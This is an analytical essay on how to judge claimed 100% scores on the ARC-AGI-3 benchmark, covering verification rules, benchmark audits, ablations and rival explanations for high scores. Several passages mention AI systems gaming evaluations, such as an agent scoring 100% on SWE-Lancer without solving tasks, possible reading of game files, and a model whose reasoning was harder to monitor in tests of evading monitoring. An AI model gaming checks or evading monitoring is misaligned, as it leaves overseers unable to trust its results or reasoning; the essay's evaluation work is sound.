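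The policy calls for a single run, which keeps costs down but doesn't show how much a score depends on luck. ARC Prize often tests several reasoning settings, however, and headlines tend to quote the best result. All the GPT-6 Astra runs also exceeded the policy's limit of $10,000 per run, yet a note on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still says that it shows only systems costing less than $10,000. The foundation may have had good reasons to make an exception for a record score, but its written rules should specify when exceptions apply.

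The academic panel consists of Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. When ARC Prize announced the verification programme, it also named Guy Van den Broeck as a member and said that the panel would audit the testing process. The panel reviews the policy and the general method but not every result, so the public has to trust the foundation's staff for any single score.

That matters because AI companies help fund the foundation. Five of them donated when the programme began, and the money went towards building ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize discloses its donors and says they get no access to hidden games and no influence over tests or the timing of results. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. These are reasonable precautions, and ARC Prize also publishes its testing software and replays. But the hidden games must stay secret,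 so outsiders can't fully repeat a verified test.

ARC Prize's policy allows it to investigate if it suspects that someone has targeted its hidden games or manipulated a result. The foundation can remove the score, announce that it was invalid, and ban those responsible from future tests, permanently if necessary.

Checking a result through the competition requires the least trust in the entrants. Kaggle runs each entry twice, once to check that the code works and again on the hidden games. The second run is offline and in Competition Mode, so the agent can't fetch answers and its makers can't step in. The prizes also encourage publication. ARC Prize awarded its *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) to the best open-source entries and linked to their code and write-ups. However, the offline rule excludes the commercial models behind most claims of a 100% score.

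### How often are agent benchmarks themselves faulty?

Even an honest run can produce a misleading score if the benchmark is faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned the known faults into an Agentic Benchmark Checklist with three parts:

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure.
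- **Outcome validity:** the benchmark records a success if, and only if, the agent solved the task.
- **Reporting:** the benchmark's makers publish their data and code, admit known weaknesses, and give suitable comparisons and a measure of statistical uncertainty.

Applying the checklist to ten popular benchmarks revealed flaws in task validity in seven, flaws in outcome validity in seven, and weak reporting in all ten. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some requests were impossible and the correct response was to change nothing. Poor isolation in SWE-Lancer allowed an agent to score 100% without solving any tasks. Flaws also made some scores too low. One agent lost 28 points on the browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, because websites had changed since the benchmark's release.

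ARC-AGI-3 does well on outcome validity because the game's own code decides whether a level is won, so there is no written answer to misjudge. Task validity depends on which games the agent plays. A program with no reasoning ability can win every public game, so the public set fails on task validity unless there is other evidence about the run. The hidden games come much closer to passing. ARC Prize reports a good deal about its results, but single runs can't provide the measure of uncertainty required by the checklist.

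In a larger audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.7, to examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of them, and in 20.6% of the tasks for agents and tool use. When the researchers checked 11 of the findings on one benchmark by hand, they fully agreed with 8. In a separate comparison, their method found 14 of 21 faults that the benchmark's maintainers had fixed independently. The 25.7% figure is therefore a rough estimate, because the agent reports some false faults and misses some real ones.

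When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from two coding benchmarks, average scores rose by nearly 10%. The faulty tasks had mostly made agents look worse than they were. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) re-examines 150 recorded failures for the same kind of error, checking whether the agent had really failed.

For a claim of 100%, checking whether the agent could have won without the ability the games are meant to test matters more than checking whether some games are impossible. A perfect score is itself good evidence that the games are winnable, because no agent could win all the ARC-AGI-3 games if a fifth of them were impossible. An audit of failures can't show whether the wins required the tested ability.

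### A reporting form

Most of these checks are easy if a team records a few facts when it publishes a score. The form below lists those facts for Agno's best run with GPT-5.6 Sol, with "Not stated" where the announcement doesn't give the information. The most important missing fact is whether the agent could read the game files, since it could run Python and the setup instructions download the games to the user's computer, though nothing suggests that it did read them.

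| Question | Agno, GPT-5.6 Sol, run "warm-3" |
|---|---|
| Score and date of announcement | 100.00%, 25 August 2026 |
| Games, levels and actions | 25 of 25 games, 183 of 183 levels, 7,189 actions |
| Which set of games? | Public; game versions not stated |
| Who ran the test? | Agno |
| Is there a scorecard? | Yes, from a replay of the finished run |
| Are replays and reasoning available? | The software records every action; the announcement quotes the agent's notes but gives no full reasoning |
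| Model and settings | GPT-5.6 Sol; reasoning effort not stated |
| Tools and memory | Python, its own run history and a store of notes (Agno's default harness) |
| What did the agent know at the start? | Notes from its own earlier runs |
| All runs with this model | The leaderboard lists three warm (100.00%, 94.81%, 100.00%) and one cold (96.15%) |
| Rule for choosing the headline run | Not stated; the headline gives the best score |
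| Access to game code or practice copies | Not stated |
| Internet access | Not stated |
| Human intervention during the run | Not stated |
| Is the code public? | Yes |
| Cost | About 80,000 output tokens per game; no price stated |
| Independent rerun | None stated |
| Result on held-out games | None; Bedi says that all scores are from the public set |

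## When is a high score evidence of autonomous reasoning?

A claim can pass all of these checks and still leave doubt about how the system won. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games records how few actions it needed. To get from there to "Astra reasons autonomously" takes an argument with five premises:

1. The games were new to the system.
2. No person supplied the strategy.
3. The system won in few actions.
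4. Winning in few actions requires a model of the game, which means knowing its objects, rules and goal well enough to predict what a move will do.
5. Building such a model unaided is autonomous reasoning.

A genuine high score can have explanations other than autonomous reasoning. The system may have searched until it hit on a solution, practised on similar games beforehand, followed its designers' ideas, or relied on external tools for the hard part.

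A high score can show that a system was autonomous in the narrow sense that it worked without help, but not that it chose its own goal. ARC Prize tells the model in its prompt that the goal is to win, so the model only has to find out what counts as winning. Before the benchmark came out, The Decoder described its purpose more broadly, as testing agency, the capacity to set goals and pursue them independently.

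### Intelligence as efficient learning

*ARC-AGI-3* takes its idea of intelligence from François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at any single task by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or practice. Such a program can beat every human at Go and be no better at learning anything else. He therefore asks how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks, relative to the knowledge and practice that went into it.

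RHAE covers only part of this, because it measures the experience a system gets inside the game but not what it learned beforehand. Suppose one model has practised on 10,000 similar games and another has never seen one. If they take the same number of actions, they get the same score, though by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. ARC Prize tries to reduce the advantage of prior experience by building games that require only core knowledge every adult has, but a model may still know more than the games require.

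Chollet also distinguishes problems that are new only to a system from those that are new to its developers as well. If an engineer who has studied ls20 tells a system to match the symbols, the game is still new to the system, but the engineer has already worked out what to do. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for success on problems that neither the system nor its developers have met, and ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to measure this. *ARC-AGI-3* compares the ideal test-taker to a person who walks into the testing centre knowing nothing about the benchmark.

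By September 2026 no leading AI company was in that position. ARC Prize had published three games in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026, and OpenAI had published an analysis of its own model's attempts at them. OpenAI was therefore familiar with the kind of game in Astra's test, although the individual games were new to it.

### Could search explain the wins?

Blind search is the easiest alternative explanation for a high score to rule out. ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average, a level with a baseline of 94 actions, the mean for the public games, would take about 45. The winner of the 2025 preview competition, which searched more or less blindly, took 255,964 actions to win 18 levels.

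(ARC Prize doesn't specify which games the 96% covers. It gives the figure as 96.0%, and no whole number out of the 183 public levels comes to that, so the semi-private games are probably included unless Astra left several public levels unfinished.)

Luck isn't a plausible explanation for a high score either. For levels after the tutorial, ARC Prize required that random play win at most once in 10,000 tries. Random play would therefore win six of these levels in a row, with one try at each, at most once in 10²⁴ attempts.

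The action count doesn't rule out search within a model's reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, using 1,024 samples per puzzle. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of thought, with some kind of evaluator selecting the promising ones. In his account, solving a new problem requires reusable knowledge and the ability to recombine it into a program for that problem. Searching through chains of thought is one way to do this, so he didn't regard it as cheating.

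In an interactive game, this kind of search supports the argument. To work out in thought where 15 moves will lead, a player has to predict the result of each one, which requires a model of the game.

A player can sometimes win a level in few actions without an accurate model of the game. Claude Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 at close to human speed with a false theory of what clicking did, so low action counts on later levels are much better evidence of reasoning than a quick win on the tutorial level.

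A move count can also be suspiciously low. If an agent completes a level that introduces a new rule in barely more moves than a fully informed player would need, it has hardly explored, which raises the question of how it knew the rule.

### Could practice on similar games explain them?

Astra's low action counts are evidence against blind search, but practice on similar games would also produce them. Someone who has played hundreds of puzzle games tries fewer useless actions in the next one. Domain-specific overfitting is therefore the most serious rival explanation for Astra's score, and testing on hidden games doesn't rule it out.

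Such practice would be easy to arrange with the method that ARC Prize suspects was behind the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, because a game automatically registers a win when the answer is right. In a February 2026 post, quoted in a Hacker News thread with intenex, Chollet predicted that scores would "go up fast" if the big labs targeted the benchmark directly. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. But a large gain in general ability would also have raised scores quickly, so the speed of the rise doesn't show which of the two caused it.

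OpenAI states that the harness settings it used for Astra "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This describes the software around the model, not how the model was trained. On an earlier benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 it submitted in 2024 on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize had no version trained without those puzzles to compare it with, so it couldn't tell how much they had helped.

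The best evidence against special preparation is that Astra improved just as sharply on tests that have nothing to do with coloured grids. These are OpenAI's own figures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a command line) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a compiled program does) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
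| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 (attacking recently found software flaws) | 5.5% | 39.0% |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore part of a broader improvement. OpenAI can hardly have trained Astra on software flaws discovered in the three months before its release. But AI companies train their models heavily for programming and security work, so the broader improvement may partly come from practice in many areas.

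OpenAI could settle much of this question by disclosing whether Astra's training included games like those in ARC-AGI-3, or by testing a version trained without them. Outsiders can only test Astra on a kind of task nobody could have prepared it for.

### Whose ideas were they?

A model can get a high score with help, by using discoveries it did not make. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games by reading GPT-5.6's manuals, which Bedi discloses, and 37.33% without them.

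In Astra's official runs, the model got only a short general prompt and, with the Provider Adapter, general memory features. These features let the model keep notes, but it still had to do the reasoning that went into them.

The more elaborate the harness, the harder it is to separate the designers' ideas from the model's. If the prompt instructs the model to write a simulation of each game, the designers have supplied a good part of the method. PRO-LONG, the harness by Fox and colleagues, supplies much less. The software adds every action and resulting frame to a log, which the model can search with code, and the prompt is about 30 lines long. In several games, the models wrote a simulation without being told to. In a level of s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed every logged action through its own simulation and compared the results with the real frames, then corrected a rule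 it had got wrong.

Fox and colleagues compare their harness, PRO-LONG, with one that has a prompt of about 600 lines telling the model to write and maintain a simulator. The other harness also has two helper agents and shows the model the game as an image. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 actions per game, PRO-LONG scored 41.2% on the public games and the other harness scored 45.1%. The difference of about four points is close to the margin of error, so the models apparently didn't need to be told to build a model of the game.

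General ideas also tend to move from harnesses into the models themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning before answering, which began as a prompting technique and was later built into products such as OpenAI's o1. Something similar may be happening with searchable logs. In its coding agent Codex, OpenAI now lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a session, much as PRO-LONG does. In this sense every model gets its methods from people, as people get theirs from teachers. The argument therefore depends on whether an idea would help with problems in general or only with these games.

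### Astra's notes and programs

ARC Prize examined Astra's replays to see how it played, and found that the model had invented a shorthand for its notes. In s5i5, a game in which the player lengthens and shortens coloured mechanisms, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the line is a plan for three changes in a fixed order. Another note from the same game lists which cell to click for each operation. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn, its position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing.

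These notes are good evidence that Astra had broken the picture down into objects, quantities and operations, which the game never names. A program that only learned which clicks change the screen wouldn't need such notes. But ARC Prize chose these examples because they were striking, and they come from public games because it can't show the hidden ones. Good notation also doesn't guarantee a good score. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 also translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, but the model scored 30.2%.

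ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs, and Astra built a new set of tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It added a second program when it learned how fights worked and a third for guards that move on patrol. A fourth compared its predictions with what actually happened. (ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the closed-off environment in which it ran code.)

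Programs are better evidence than notes because other people can test them. A note may be vague, or right by accident. A simulation of the game makes a definite prediction for every move, including moves the agent never made, and anyone with a copy of the game can check those predictions. If most are right, the agent had a model of the game.

### From traces to causes

A trace can reveal that an agent held a false theory, as it did when ARC Prize compared the reasoning in 160 replays with correct strategies. It can also provide some evidence of understanding if it shows that the agent wrote down a rule, predicted the next frame correctly and only then used the rule to win. But a trace can't establish that the written reasoning caused the win, because the model may have picked its move in some other way and written a plausible explanation for it.

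Astra's traces need particular care, partly because OpenAI hides the private reasoning. OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. It attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and to its solving problems in fewer written steps. Astra scored 96.7% on the semi-private games with its reasoning effort set to none, so there may be little reasoning to read for many of them.

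To find a cause, researchers have to change something and see what happens. One way is an ablation, which removes a single part of a system. Fox and colleagues did this for GPT-5.5 on the public games:

| What the agent had | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, no log | 24.0% |
| The log, which it could only read | 23.1% |
| The log and text search | 27.2% |
| The log, text search and Python | 38.3% |
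| The log and all tools | 41.2% |
| The log and all tools, with its own files erased after every call | 40.7% |

The log helped only once the agent could analyse it with code. More surprisingly, erasing all the agent's own notes and programs after every call made almost no difference, evidently because the agent could recreate what it needed from the log. Someone reading those files would probably have thought them essential. Reading Astra's notes and programs therefore can't show whether they are key to its success or just as dispensable, and finding out would require erasing them and measuring the score.

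The agent did well with or without the log in sb26 and cd82, where the current frame shows nearly everything a player needs. In m0r0, the player has to steer two blocks through a maze at once. With the log, GPT-5.5 wrote its own rules for how the blocks move, searched for routes of more than 50 actions, and scored 100% in all five runs. Without the log, it averaged 34.2%. This pattern is what we would expect if the agent wins games like m0r0 by learning from the results of its earlier moves.

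The other way to find a cause is to alter the games. ARC Prize could swap the keys, change the colours or rotate the screen, which should barely affect a player who works out the controls from scratch. It could reverse one rule at level 5 and count how many moves the agent takes to notice. To test for habits from practice, it could break the studio's conventions by putting a hard level first or removing the bar that shows how many moves remain. People would have to play the altered games too, since a change that slows an agent may also slow them. ARC Prize's account of Astra includes no test of this kind.

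GPT-5.5's results also varied from run to run. Its average score was 41.2%, but counting only its best of five runs on each game raises that to 60.1%. It therefore worked out some games on one attempt and failed them on another, so a single win shows that a model can understand a game, but not that it does so reliably.

### The cost of a win

A player uses other resources besides actions. Astra's best run cost about $342 a game, roughly 27 times the fee of about $13 that ARC Prize paid a human player. ARC Prize adds that most of the fee pays for the person's time. The energy a brain uses during a game would cost about 0.07 cents as electricity, and Astra cost half a million times that.

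The second comparison, between OpenAI's price and the running cost of a brain, is unfair. The price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity, so it should be compared with a person's wage. That comparison matters by ARC Prize's own standards. When o3 scored 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, against about $5 for a person, ARC Prize began requiring every reported result to include cost. A definition of intelligence as efficiency should count cost as well as the resource on which AI does best.

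But cost reflects how efficient the reasoning is, not whether there was any. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's runs became cheaper as its reasoning effort went up, which would be unusual for brute force. Prices are also falling quickly, so an objection based on cost may not hold for long. The Tycho team's run with GPT-6.2 Sol cost $31, or $1.24 a game, a tenth of what ARC Prize paid people. This comparison is loose, because the agent played public games with a special harness, while the people were first-time players.

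### Fixed rules and definite endings

ARC Prize itself points out that its games are deterministic and closed-ended. In a deterministic game, one clear observation can settle a question. Outside such games, a person or an agent often has to decide whether a result was typical or a fluke. Each level also ends with a clear signal of success, which most work lacks. An agent that writes a report or runs an experiment has to judge for itself when it has finished and whether the result is good.

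The objection limits what a high score shows, but it doesn't rule out reasoning. Chess problems and mathematical proofs also have fixed rules, and people reason about those. Winning these games is evidence that a system can discover exact rules from a few observations and plan with them. Handling chance, vague goals and unreliable feedback are further abilities that need separate tests.

### Are a model with tools and a person without them comparable?

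ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad and no way to run code, whereas an agent in PRO-LONG can keep a perfect record of every frame and test plans in a simulation. A person with a complete log and a few hours to program would surely use fewer actions too, so beating the human baseline with these tools doesn't show that the agent is the better learner. ARC Prize therefore treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools.

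The objection is weaker for Astra, because ARC Prize gave it no tools for running code in its official runs. (*ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a provider could be running its own tools behind the interface, out of testers' sight.) Astra still received each frame as exact numbers and could write coordinates into its notes, while people had to judge positions by eye and remember them. That difference may account for part of the 51.7%.

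The objection also conflates two claims. Showing that Astra learns more efficiently than people requires giving both the same tools. But a system can use general tools such as Python and still have worked out a game without help, as long as it decided for itself how to use them.

### Do the scores predict performance on other tasks?

If ARC-AGI-3 measures a general ability, models that do well on it should also do well on other work that involves many steps. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the earlier tests in the series had predictive power. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low while models only got larger, and rose when models began to reason before answering. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 coincided with the arrival of useful coding agents. But the foundation picked out these episodes in hindsight, and there are only two of them.

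A comparison between models gives a mixed picture. The table combines scores that ARC Prize lists for ARC-AGI-3 with programming results from OpenAI's launch page:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE | FrontierCode Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | 57.9% | 74.1% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.0% | 19.1% | 73.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 52.6% | 73.7% | 63.6% |
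| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 60.6% |

Astra ranks first on every test, but the order of the other three models varies. Gemini 3.8 Flash is second on ARC-AGI-3 and far behind on two of the three programming tests. Sol has by far the lowest ARC-AGI-3 score but is almost level with the others on DeepSWE. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the ARC-AGI-3 column mixes harnesses. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, which might have put it second. Small differences on the other tests are not very reliable, because five figures on OpenAI's page changed after publication, according to a Fortune investigation that Constantin describes.

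Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, compared Astra with Sol on a wide range of work. At launch, Astra scored about the same as Sol overall on the firm's Intelligence Index. After the firm rebuilt the index with harder tasks and more private test material, Astra led 53 to 47. Astra scored 19 points higher than Sol on Terminal-Bench and nine points higher on a test of business workflows. It scored four points lower on DeepSWE, where OpenAI's figures show a small gain.

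Astra scored higher than Sol on one test of professional work and lower on another. The firm scores both tests with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one model's work beats the other's. Astra rated about 90 points higher on projects that take several weeks, so its work should beat Sol's about 63% of the time. On shorter tasks from 44 occupations, it rated about 45 points lower, so it should win about 44% of the time.

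Astra averaged 24 turns on those shorter tasks, compared with Sol's 45. Taking fewer turns might have caused the drop, though Artificial Analysis doesn't claim that it did. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a player for stopping as soon as the level is won. In a job with no clear signal that the work is complete, using fewer turns can mean stopping too early.

NetHack is closer to ARC-AGI-3, though it is much longer and depends heavily on chance. Fox and colleagues report that Astra's best score in five attempts with BALROG's official agent was 20.6% on BALROG's scale, the score that PRO-LONG beat. No other model on BALROG's leaderboard had done better, so Astra's lead seems to carry over to NetHack. Its near-perfect record does not, although BALROG's agent also lets a model see much less of its own history than the Provider Adapter does.

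A high ARC-AGI-3 score seems to go with a strong model, as a high score on most hard tests does. There is little sign so far that it predicts performance on a particular kind of work.

### Saturation and AGI

ARC Prize says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. Constantin reports that ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

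Chollet had taken the same position on o3 in 2024 and proposed a different test. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that test, the caution about o3 was justified. After scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored only 1% to 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder, though the version OpenAI released was not the one ARC Prize had tested. Leading models then learned to solve ARC-AGI-2 but initially scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

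The obvious way to apply Chollet's test to Astra would be a fourth set of tasks that ordinary people find easy. But for its next benchmarks, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Ordinary people don't find either easy, so a low score would show a limit of AI, but not the gap between AI and people that the series set out to measure.

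### What each step requires

Somebody who wants to move from "it won these games" to "it reasons autonomously" has to exclude a different rival at each step:

| Claim | Rival explanation | Evidence that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The system won these games | A scoring error or an invented result | A record of the moves, scored by the official games |
| It can win unseen games of this kind | Knowledge of particular games, or a lucky run | Held-out games, with several complete runs and all of them reported |
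| It did not rely on blind search | Trying moves until something works | Action counts near the human baseline on later levels as well as the tutorial |
| It had a model of the game | A false theory that happened to work | Correct predictions for moves it had not yet made, and quick recovery when a rule changes |
| It built the model itself | Manuals, hints or a method fitted to these games | A general prompt and harness, no notes at the start, and ablations of whatever the designers added |
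| It learned efficiently in Chollet's sense | Practice on similar games | Disclosure of the training data, or success on a kind of task that its developers could not have prepared for |
| It reasons autonomously outside such games | An ability limited to fixed rules and clear endings | Success without help on tasks that involve chance, vague goals and no signal that the work is done |
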